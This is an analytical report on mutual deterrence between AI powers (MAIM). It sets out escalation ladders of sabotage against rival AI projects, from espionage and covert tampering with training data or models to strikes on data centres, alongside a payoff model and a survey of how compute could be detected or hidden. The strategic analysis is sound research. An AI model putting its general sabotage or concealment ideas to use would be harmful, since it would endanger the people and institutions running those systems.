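# Deterrence between AI powers and the leading power's incentives to accept it

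## The idea of deterring a rival's AI project

Under a proposed form of deterrence between AI powers, each state would hold back from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named the best-known version mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which any state's bid for AI dominance provokes sabotage by its rivals. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

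Most writers on the subject take the United States as the leading power, the state ahead in AI development, and China as the lagging power, the rival that American success would threaten, but the logic applies to any such pair. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage, since Russia has no other way to compete in AI.

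The idea of stopping AI projects by force predates the term MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opens with a 2023 *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. He called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and said its signatories should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Yudkowsky wanted force to back an agreement, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to threaten force without one, out of fear for their own survival.

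### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

The Center on Law and Security (2015) defines deterring someone as influencing their calculation of costs and benefits so that they don't do something you want to prevent. The deterring state sets a red line and threatens, explicitly or implicitly, to act if its rival crosses it. The threat works only if the rival believes that the state has both the means and the will to carry it out. A simple model of the two sides' decisions can make these conditions more precise.

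Deterrence takes two main forms. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to securing a car. A thief will look for an easier target if the car has an alarm and nothing valuable on the seat. Deterrence by punishment works by threatening a penalty afterwards, even if the act succeeds. MIRI's examples from ordinary statecraft are arming an ally so that it can beat back an invasion (denial) and threatening the invader with economic sanctions (punishment).

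Nuclear deterrence rests mostly on punishment. No superpower could count on stopping a large missile attack, but it could threaten to ruin the attacker in return. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) became the classic explanation of why owning nuclear weapons is not enough to make this threat credible. If a surprise attack can destroy the bombers on their airfields, the threat is empty, and the bombers give the rival a reason to attack early. Deterrence therefore requires a second-strike capability, which Air & Space Forces Magazine defines as the ability to strike back even after a well-coordinated surprise attack.

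A university course page, *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, distinguishes two quantities. D1 is the damage the United States could inflict on the Soviet Union by striking first with everything it had, and D2 is the damage it could still inflict after an all-out Soviet attack on its forces. D2 is smaller, but it is the one that deters, because a Soviet leader planning a surprise attack has to consider retaliation by the surviving forces. The course page dates the "delicate balance" to 1953–1961 and mutual deterrence to 1968 onwards. Much of this change came from better hardware. From 1960, according to The Defense Post (2024), the United States fielded Minuteman missiles on land and Polaris missiles in submarines alongside its dispersed bombers, and no Soviet first strike could have destroyed them all.

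*Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent's memoir of Pentagon analysis, describes a study he led on every available means of limiting the damage from a Soviet attack, from missile defences to fallout shelters. The Soviet Union could overwhelm any such protection by building a larger attack, and for less than the United States had spent. American policy turned towards making the second strike secure. MAD therefore requires that each side's weapons can survive an attack and that its population remains exposed to one. Neither government gains by striking first, and neither has to hurry in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate. Strategists use "strategic stability" to mean the absence of strong incentives to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more weapons in peacetime.

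### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the dilemma a lagging power faces if its rival builds a superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can get its way against any other state and keep that position. If the rival loses control, the system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop, and everyone is in danger, including the rival's allies. Both outcomes threaten the lagging power's survival, so it has reason to worry even if it doesn't know which is likelier.

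Such a lead would come from automated AI research. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI systems carrying out AI research and development with full autonomy, each generation designing the next. In an interview published as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the example of a company with perhaps 200 researchers that copies a capable AI researcher 100,000 times, with the copies working around the clock at a hundred times human speed. The state that hosts the company might then develop a missile defence that works, or sensors that make the oceans transparent enough to find submarines. Whether nuclear forces would lose their deterrent value is disputed, but the lagging power has to plan for the possibility.

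The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a rival builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, but doesn't dominate anyone because others are close behind. Wildeford and Delaney argue this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, noting that China trailed the United States by only about six months when they wrote, and could probably steal a leading model if it wanted one. A defender of the MAIM paper, replying below their essay, grants that states fear a gap in capability and would have little reason for sabotage if that gap were sure to stay small. The reply is that once AI automates AI research, a six-month lead might mean decades of progress rather than a somewhat better product. The whole case for MAIM depends on this forecast of how fast research can accelerate when it no longer waits for people, or at least on governments believing it.

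The next step in the argument is that states will not wait to find out. A promise of good behaviour from the leading power would not reassure them much, because nobody could enforce it once that power dominated everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence was for peaceful purposes only. They also think governments can prepare without unusual foresight, because intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and cyber commands already plan attacks on it as part of their jobs.

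The next step in the argument is that AI projects are easier to attack than to protect. This claim plays the same role as Kent's finding did for nuclear weapons. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but the work would take time and money away from the race, so a leading power that did this might lose its lead.

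If all of this holds, a bid for dominance invites sabotage, and a government that understands this has little reason to make one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) contrasts this with a race, in which each side tries to slow the other while speeding up itself. Under mutual deterrence, a state that wants its rival to slow down has to slow down too.

### The ladder of escalation and the measures to steady it

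Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions as a ladder, from the quiet to the catastrophic:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building, where, and how far along it is.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers tamper with training data, with the model or with chip production, so that the project underperforms and its developers may not know why.
3. Overt cyberattacks. The saboteur visibly disables a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
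4. Kinetic strikes, meaning physical attacks on the data centres themselves.
5. Broader hostilities, in which the saboteur threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The authors treat a kinetic strike as a last resort, and Hendrycks has called it unnecessary as long as an attacker can cut the power. Delaney describes a more extreme escalation ladder that includes frequent assassinations of leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and high-altitude nuclear detonations that would wreck electronics across the continental United States.

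Escalating in steps gives the target a chance to back down after a small attack, before a large one. It also shows the attacker whether a small attack is enough, which nobody knows beforehand. The form of deterrence changes as the attacks escalate. On the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, the threat is denial, meaning that the project will fail. This is an unusual kind of denial, because the deterring state disables its rival's project instead of protecting its own assets. At the top, where the targets are no longer AI projects, the threat is punishment, and MIRI notes that students of deterrence often regard punishment as more escalatory than denial. Deterrence therefore relies mostly on the lower rungs. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously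 unstable.

The measures that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose follow from this worry. States should tell each other what the escalation ladder looks like, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They should develop cyberattacks that could disable a project, so that they never need to use missiles. They should build data centres far from cities and power them from plants separate from the grid that heats people's homes. This is modelled on "city avoidance", the nuclear planners' practice of aiming at military bases. They should also open projects to inspection, so that a rival can distinguish an ordinary commercial service from a rush to build superintelligence without relying on spies. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another inspect from the air what they might have preferred to hide.

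One proposal, which goes against usual security practice, is that states should avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival could read as preparation for a bid for dominance. Delaney explains that, for someone who wants MAIM to work, this would mean stopping short of the highest grade of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into the projects and interfere through cyberattacks before considering missile strikes.

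### Retaliation against prevention

The comparison with MAD has helped spread the idea but has also caused much of the confusion about it. Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the acronym largely as an allusion to MAD. The main difference is timing. Under MAD a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to prevent a build-up before any attack, and perhaps before the other side has thought of one. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which is very different from the standoff between Washington and Moscow.

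MAIM also requires an AI project to stay vulnerable to a rival's attack, and the deterrent disappears once the owner has secured it against attack. In nuclear deterrence, a vulnerable weapon is a danger to everyone, because the enemy is tempted to strike it and its owner is tempted to fire before losing it.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD hold: a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line, the victim can see it coming, the victim knows who launched it, the means of retaliation survive, retaliation very probably succeeds, the weapons stay under their owners' control, and both sides understand all this. They find all seven absent or doubtful for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are the wrong tests for MAIM because it doesn't depend on retaliating or on knowing who attacked.

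They are right about part of the list. Sabotage can discourage a developer who never learns who did it, and a lagging power that acts before the superintelligence exists does not need forces that could survive an attack by one. The risk of losing control of AI even counts in favour of deterrence, because it gives rivals a further motive to intervene. But the remaining items apply to prevention as well as retaliation. A state that means to prevent something has to recognise it, see it in time and be able to stop it, and the other side has to know that. Recognising the threat and seeing it in time are arguably harder for prevention, because the saboteur acts on a forecast of where a research programme is heading, while the nuclear retaliator responds to an event.

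*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats mutual threats of sabotage as one of several possible futures, lists three precedents for prevention: the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states do sabotage rivals' programmes, but they are weaker evidence for MAIM between the United States and China. The Allies were already at war with Germany, and in the other two cases the saboteurs were much stronger than their targets. Under MAIM, a lagging power would have to sabotage a nuclear-armed state that is ahead of it, in peacetime.

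### A description and a recommendation

The term MAIM is used for two claims. The descriptive claim is that mutual deterrence already exists or will arise by default, because rivals can cripple each other's AI projects and will have reason to. The normative claim is that states should cultivate this deterrence and make it more stable. Hendrycks and colleagues make both claims, and write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurs the two, and the defender who replied below their essay conceded that the paper could have been clearer.

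Delaney later broke the descriptive claim into three premises and assigned each a probability. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%). The second is that, given this expectation, China will sabotage American AI development (about 60%). The third is that, given both, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%). The probabilities multiply to roughly 25%. These figures are one analyst's judgement, and Delaney counts the second premise as true only if attacks delay American development by at least six months. If the threat alone kept Washington from racing, Beijing would not need to attack, and the premise would count as false even though deterrence had fully succeeded. The 25% may therefore somewhat understate the chance that the threat restrains anyone.

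A working deterrent would at least involve threats. In April 2025 MIRI asked why no one could yet observe threats or sabotage against AI progress, beyond export controls. A month earlier, Hendrycks had said that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not suppose China was thinking in these terms. Eighteen months later there is more alarm but still little sign of deterrence. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That warning stops well short of a red line. Donald Trump saw no reason to slow down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said that month, a remark that Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, discusses alongside Cold War game theory. A president who felt the threat of sabotage might well talk differently. The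 vulnerability that MAIM describes may already exist, but deterrence also requires leaders to recognize it.

Someone can accept the prediction without the recommendation, or the recommendation without the prediction. One person might expect China to threaten sabotage and conclude that the United States should harden its data centres and promise massive retaliation, an alternative that Wildeford and Delaney sketch and call risky. Another might think that no balance of deterrence will arise by itself and want governments to build one. Delaney traces the disagreement to three judgements on which reasonable people differ widely: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to learn to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how much worse or better a future shared with China would be than one under American dominance.

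Researchers also disagree about whether threatening sabotage is legitimate. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that the threat against it is self-defence. Their answer is persuasive if the project is such a bid. It is harder to apply to a private company that says it is building a better research assistant, which is how most frontier AI projects look from outside until very late.

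MAIM's defenders present it as a temporary measure. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off a destabilising race "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. A breakout (a dash to superintelligence before rivals can stop it) would remain possible during that time. Delaney thinks that whether anyone attempts one in secret will depend largely on verification.

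## When the threat works: a model of two decisions

Deterrence between AI powers depends on two decisions: whether the leading power races, and whether the lagging power attacks if it does. Each government has to guess what the other will do.

MIRI expanded the basic requirement of means and will into a checklist of seven conditions, drawing on the work of Michael Mazarr, a deterrence scholar at RAND:

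1. The deterred state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. The deterring state can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The deterred state believes that its rival is able to carry out the threat.
5. The deterred state believes that its rival is willing to do so, despite the cost to the rival itself.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the deterred state could gain.
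7. The deterred state responds to costs and benefits.

In a talk summarised by SMA (2018), a programme that briefs American military planners, Mazarr himself gave a longer list of 12 variables that govern whether deterrence succeeds.

MIRI uses American policy on Taiwan as its example. The unwanted action is a Chinese invasion, the red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic damage. China cannot invade without crossing that line, and the whole world would see it. AI research has no equivalent event. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line, but MIRI argues that a state might get from there to a decisive advantage before anyone could respond, and that it might approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI considers the lack of a clear red line that rivals can monitor to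 be the main weakness of MAIM.

Delaney counters that a vague line can deter too. NATO countries haven't announced exactly what a Russian jet must do before they shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot.

The checklist doesn't specify how strong each condition has to be, or whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A small model helps answer both questions.

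### The two decisions

This model is the report's own illustration, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The leading power either races to superintelligence or holds back. If it races, the lagging power may or may not detect the race in time to attack, and the attack may or may not stop it. If nobody stops the race, the leading power becomes dominant and the lagging power becomes subject to it. If an attack succeeds, both sides return to the status quo, minus whatever each lost because of the attack.

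| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| W | Value of dominance to the leading power | 100 |
| S | Value of the shared status quo to the leading power | 60 |
| R | Value of the status quo to the lagging power (subjection is worth 0) | 60 |
| C | Cost of an attack to the leading power | 40 |
| K | Cost of an attack to the lagging power, including any retaliation | 20 |
| d | Probability that the lagging power detects a race in time | 0.8 |
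| s | Probability that an attack stops the race | 0.7 |
| p | The lagging power's belief, when it decides, that a race is under way | 1 |
| f | Probability of a false alarm when the leading power is holding back | 0 |

The lagging power's decision comes first in the analysis, because the leading power has to anticipate it. If the lagging power does nothing, it keeps the status quo only if there was no race, so it can expect (1 − p) × R. If it attacks, it also keeps the status quo when there was a race and the attack stopped it. That adds p × s × R to its prospects and costs it K. Attacking is therefore the better choice when

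p × s × R > K.

In the baseline the left side is 1 × 0.7 × 60 = 42, which exceeds 20, so the lagging power would attack, and the leading power has reason to believe that it would. A state whose sabotage is likely to work has more reason to carry it out, so this inequality links capability and will, which MIRI lists as separate conditions.

Holding back gives the leading power S. If it races, an attack stops it with probability d × s and leaves it with S, and otherwise it gets W. It also pays C whenever an attack comes, which happens with probability d. Racing is therefore worth (d × s) × S + (1 − d × s) × W − d × C on average. Comparing this with S and rearranging, the leading power holds back if

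(1 − d × s) × (W − S) ≤ d × C.

The left side is what the leading power expects to gain by racing, and the right side is the damage it expects from attacks. In the baseline, d × s is 0.56, so the expected gain is 0.44 × 40 = 17.6. The expected damage is 0.8 × 40 = 32. Racing is worth 45.6 on average and holding back is worth 60, so deterrence holds and the lagging power never has to attack.

Deterrence in this model depends more on the damage from an attack, C, than one might expect from a theory of denial. If C were zero, the leading power would race unless detection and sabotage were both certain, since it would lose nothing by trying for dominance. This is partly because the model leaves out the expense of the race itself. A government that had to spend a fortune on the project would mind a high risk of failure even if the attack did no other harm. But the result agrees with MIRI's worry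 that denial is too weak a threat unless it can all but guarantee failure, because a state that hopes for dominance may put up with delays. With the baseline chances of detection and success, C has to be at least 22 to deter the leading power. Wrecked hardware and lost time would count towards that figure.

### How much detection is enough

Halving the detection probability d to 0.4 reverses the result. The leading power expects to gain 0.72 × 40 = 28.8 from racing and to suffer 0.4 × 40 = 16 in damage, so it races. With the other numbers unchanged, it races whenever d is below about 0.59.

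That figure is the gain from racing undetected divided by the loss from being detected. An undetected race is worth 100, which is 40 more than holding back. A race that the lagging power detects is worth 32 on average, so detection lowers the value of racing by 68, and 40/68 is about 0.59.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the same kind of calculation and gets a much lower figure. Gan models an agreed pause in AI development, in which a country responds to cheating by restarting its own programme, not by sabotaging the cheat's. In the worked example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected breakout 3.2, and an open race 1.0. Cheating gains a country 0.7 if undetected, and detection lowers its payoff by 2.2, so a detection probability of about 32% is enough to deter it. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values behind these payoffs, and the same is true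 of the baseline here. The two examples show only that the detection probability needed for deterrence depends heavily on how bad it is to be caught.

A threat can also be strong enough to deter a government that weighs the odds and still give poor protection against a reckless one. In Gan's example, a country that broke out anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time. In the baseline here, a leading power that ignored the threat would achieve dominance 44% of the time.

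Detection also has to come early enough, and the time available can shrink during a pause. In Gan's model, the lagging country starts six months behind and needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has paused. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries' stock of compute would have kept growing. An inspection effort that had a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time at the start of the pause would then have only about a 17% chance.

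### Attacking without an alarm

When detection is poor, the lagging power has no reason to wait until it detects a race before attacking. It can make the same calculation as the leading power and conclude that a race is probably under way. If it can attack just as effectively without detecting the race, the attack still gains it 42 and loses it 20. A leading power that expects an attack whatever it does would get 32 by racing and 20 by holding back, so it races. The leading power ends up with 32 and the lagging power with 22, although each would have had 60 under the status quo.

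The same outcome is possible in the baseline, despite good detection, if each side is convinced that the other will do its worst. Gan finds something similar for an agreed pause. Even when the terms make cooperation possible, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because neither side gains by pausing alone.

Political scientists had worked out much of this logic for ordinary weapons programmes. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, studied a state that may secretly invest in arms and a rival that may attack to prevent it. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If not, the state may hope to finish arming before its rival can stop it, and the rival may strike without conclusive evidence.

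In Debs and Monteiro's simplest version, the rival receives a signal that sometimes misses a state's weapons programme but never reports one that doesn't exist. Peace is secure if the new arms would not be worth their cost, or if detection is likely enough to deter the investment. War becomes possible when the arms are worth buying despite the risk of detection and the shift in power would hurt the rival more than a war. Both sides must then be unpredictable, so the state invests only some of the time and the rival sometimes attacks after detecting nothing. Better signals make the conditions for war rarer. Where those conditions still arise, better signals make war less likely and reduce the share of wars that the rival starts by mistake.

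In their model, preventive war always stops the programme, whereas sabotage in the model here fails 30% of the time. This makes the AI case worse, because a leading power that expects to be attacked whatever it does still has some chance of winning, and so more reason to race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion because it leaves the lagging power no effective reply. In that paper, a nuclear first strike becomes less attractive as the destruction from retaliation rises, but the winner of a race to human-level AI dominates its rival in every domain and has no retaliation to fear. Setting d to zero in the model here gives the same answer, since nothing then offsets the appeal of dominance. Supporters of MAIM would reply that the lagging power acts before the race is over, but that argument depends on d and s being well above zero.

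### Sabotage and defence

The lagging power will not attack if the attack is too unlikely to work. With K at 20 and R at 60, it will attack only if s exceeds one third. At s = 0.3, attacking would prevent an expected loss of 18 but cause it a loss of 20. If the attack came, the leading power's expected damage of 32 would still slightly exceed its expected gain of 30.4. But the leading power knows the attack will not come, so it races despite the threat.

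Above that threshold, better detection matters more to the leading power than better sabotage. From the baseline, adding 0.1 to d makes racing worse by 6.8, while adding 0.1 to s makes it worse by 3.2. If a race goes undetected, the leading power avoids both the sabotage and the damage that comes with it. Even if every attack succeeded, the lagging power would need to detect at least half of all races.

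Outside observation (what a rival can see without spying) therefore strengthens deterrence by raising d. Intelligence from inside the project also raises d, and it can raise s by showing saboteurs where the project is fragile. It also helps the lagging power tell a race from ordinary research. Defence weakens deterrence, because secrecy lowers d and hardening lowers s.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes how this leaves only a narrow range of acceptable security. Projects need enough protection to keep their models from terrorists and other non-state actors, but not so much that rival governments can no longer see their progress or interfere with it. Projects are probably both highly visible and highly vulnerable to sabotage while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but either could change.

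A lagging power that faces strong defences could threaten something more violent, but a more destructive threat can deter less. Suppose a missile strike would stop the race nine times out of ten, but the likely retaliation would leave the lagging power 55 worse off. The strike's expected benefit would be 0.9 × 60 = 54, so the lagging power would do slightly better not to strike. The leading power might fear such a strike far more than a cyberattack and still ignore the threat, because it doesn't expect its rival to carry it out.

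### False alarms

So far, every alarm has been true. Suppose instead that the lagging power sees signs of a race with probability f when the leading power is in fact holding back, and that it attacks whenever it sees such signs. Holding back is then worth only S − f × C, and the leading power's condition becomes

(1 − d × s) × (W − S) ≤ (d − f) × C.

With f at 0.2, the right side falls from 32 to 24, which is still above 17.6. If f rises above 0.36, deterrence fails, because the leading power faces so many attacks while behaving well that it might as well race.

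False alarms also give the lagging power a reason not to act. Suppose it thought the chance of a race was 10% before any alarm. In 100 such situations, it would get 8 true alarms (80% of 10) and 18 false ones (20% of 90). Only 8 of the 26 alarms would mean a race, so p is about 0.31. The expected benefit of attacking is then about 13, well below the cost of 20, so the lagging power ignores the alarm. Attacking is worthwhile only if p is at least about 0.48.

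This makes complete deterrence hard to sustain. The better the threat works, the less the lagging power expects a race, and the more inclined it is to dismiss an alarm as a mistake. A leading power that understands this can risk racing. With f at 0.2, the leading power still races about 19% of the time, and the lagging power attacks after about 86% of alarms. At those rates, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour.

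The lagging power could escape the problem by committing in advance. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) studies a coalition whose response follows automatically from its voting rule, so only the adversary makes a strategic choice. A rule that lets the coalition respond easily makes its threat more credible but also raises the risk of escalating without cause. A lagging power that promised to answer every alarm would face the same trade-off, and at f = 0.2 it would attack one time in five when the leading power was holding back. Checking each alarm through espionage would be safer, if the race left enough time.

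### What the model leaves out

The lagging power in the model knows that dominance by its rival would mean subjection. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), only the leading state knows whether it would use a decisive strategic advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. The leading state can signal restraint before the rival decides whether to start a preventive conflict. In the model's baseline, the lagging power would no longer gain by attacking if it saw a better than 52% chance that a dominant rival would leave it alone.

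The model also includes only one lagging power. If two rivals each had an independent 80% chance of detecting a race, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of them detected it. But two rivals would also produce more false alarms, and each might prefer to leave the dangerous work of sabotage to the other.

In the model, a successful attack stops the developer permanently, whereas a real developer could repair the damage and start again. Debs and Monteiro allow for this in a longer version of their own model, where a preventive war keeps the target from arming for only a limited number of periods. If the delay is short, the war may not be worth fighting, and the target arms without being attacked. The rival could offer concessions to discourage the target from arming, but concessions also make war more tempting, because a war would remove the threat without them.

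Private firms complicate the leading power's decision further. A company can start a race even if its government hasn't decided to, and it would suffer only part of the damage if a rival power attacked. Delaney expects Washington to take a more active role if China begins sabotage. MIRI says a government may instead let its companies continue because it fears that any interference would spoil its chance of winning.

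Finally, both governments in the model decide only by average payoff. MIRI notes that cautious leaders might hold back from a race with a favourable average payoff if the chance of failure was high. Fear or ambition could also push leaders into a race with poor odds.

### Delaney's three premises

Delaney estimates roughly 25% for MAIM by multiplying three personal judgements rather than comparing payoffs: about 70% that China fears losing its power, 60% that it then resorts to sabotage, and 60% that the United States then backs down.

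The estimate is 70% because Delaney expects China to become much more aware of AI's importance as its effects become visible, but doubts that the Chinese establishment will take speculative talk of total dominance seriously. On the second premise, Delaney finds the strategic case for sabotage strong but thinks it may be psychologically and institutionally hard to begin. A war over Taiwan would make it easier, since attacks on American soil would then seem less outlandish. On the third, Delaney thinks a determined China could do considerable damage without nuclear weapons and that Americans would much rather avoid a major war than win dominance.

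Delaney multiplies the figures after describing the premises as "largely independent". Multiplying them doesn't require independence, because each later probability is already conditional on the earlier premises. The harder problem is that the decisions depend on one another. As Delaney points out, China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce American retaliation, so the 60% for the second premise depends on a guess about the third. In the payoff model, that expectation enters through K.

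One reader who commented below Delaney's essay put the first premise at 90%, the third at 70%, and the second at about 95% for low-level sabotage such as cyberattacks but only 20% for direct strikes. With the figure for low-level sabotage, the three estimates multiply to about 60%, though the reader warned that the premises are highly correlated. Another reader thought 70% was far too high for the first premise, because Chinese technology executives could always assure the party leadership that China was only a little behind. Much of the gap between 25% and 60% comes from different definitions of success for the second premise. The first reader's 95% covers any campaign of low-level sabotage, while Delaney counts only attacks that delay the United States by six months or more, and the first reader was unsure whether sabotage would slow American development that much.

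## What a rival can see and what it must find out by spying

In the payoff model, deterrence failed when the lagging power's chance of detecting a race fell below about 59%, or when false alarms became too frequent. Both rates depend on what a rival can learn about a foreign AI project. Anyone with satellite images and enough time can estimate the size of a large data centre. A rival can learn what the newest model can do, or how much of a company's research now runs without people, only if the company publishes the facts or a spy or inspector obtains them.

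### What shows from outside

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. These buildings turn almost all their electricity into heat, so they need a lot of cooling equipment for their floor area, much of it outdoors.

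Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, keeps a public catalogue of the largest sites. Its researchers find candidates in public sources and check them against permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Epoch has this way located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Another Epoch dataset traces 15.7 million of the chips, about 78%, to the companies that own them.

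The 15% is a minimum, because Epoch looked only for the biggest and most visible sites, and intelligence agencies also have informants, intercepted messages and better satellites. But a rival that knows who owns a chip may still not know which building it is in. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch could not trace to a company in this way, it attributes 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

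New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines. Published documents also help a rival track chips. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. These documents show the military buying advanced American chips, and AI models trained on American hardware or by imitating American models.

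Smaller sites are much harder to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes, measured in H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power):

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled plant | Very few buildings of the same size |
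| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | Ordinary commercial air conditioning |

The largest of these sites needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, just 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of towers beside such a small building looks unusual. Joshua Clymer, whose work Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, built a program to find data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis, and that a government might find smaller sites with more effort.

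Electricity records are of limited use for identifying data centres, because cold stores, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw a high and steady load. American officials have identified 137 mining sites in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation to read the records, or would have to steal them. Aircraft could photograph a site in much finer detail than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them.

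Even a perfect photograph would not show what the owner uses the chips for. The same building could serve paying customers, train the next model or run thousands of automated researchers. This limit matters most when the United States is the leading power. American companies build their largest data centres in full view, and a race to superintelligence would probably take place in buildings that Chinese analysts have already identified. In the model's terms, outside observation makes China unlikely to overlook the hardware but does little to prevent false alarms about its purpose.

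### Hiding a project

A state that expects sabotage has a reason to build at hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. Using ownership figures, they estimate a rough upper limit of around a million unaccounted-for chips, excluding those that further work could probably trace.

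Smuggled chips leave few formal records, and a government that expects restrictions might stockpile chips in advance. It could then hide them underground or under the sea. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find underwater data centres, or any other hidden site with strict security. Other sensors might detect digging, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that they might not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction. A hidden site would not necessarily need the public grid either, because 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate.

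The new military headquarters in south-west Beijing, often called Beijing Military City, shows how little an analyst can conclude from satellite images. It covers roughly 1,500 acres, about ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction that satellites cannot see into. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* presents a hidden AI data centre there only as a possibility, and points out that the site's official purpose would explain any amount of security. A worried government could not rule out a data centre from orbit, but it would have no more reason to suspect this site than any other large military complex.

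Some estimates of how many chips could be found are far higher. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* relays an estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare. Both figures assume much more cooperation than Epoch's 15% does. They come from discussions of *Plan A*, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a verified agreement between the United States and China. Under that agreement, both governments would control chip sales, admit auditors and trace old chips through the manufacturers' customer records. Without an agreement, a lagging power would know less than these inspectors but more than Epoch does.

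The AI Futures Project has also estimated how much computing power a cheat could hide, and a reader's comment below a follow-up post quotes the figure. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming competent work on both sides. The central estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a small share of the world's stock by then but fifteen times the size of the cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten consider hard to conceal. The estimate doesn't account for the chance that the United States finds the chips later. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

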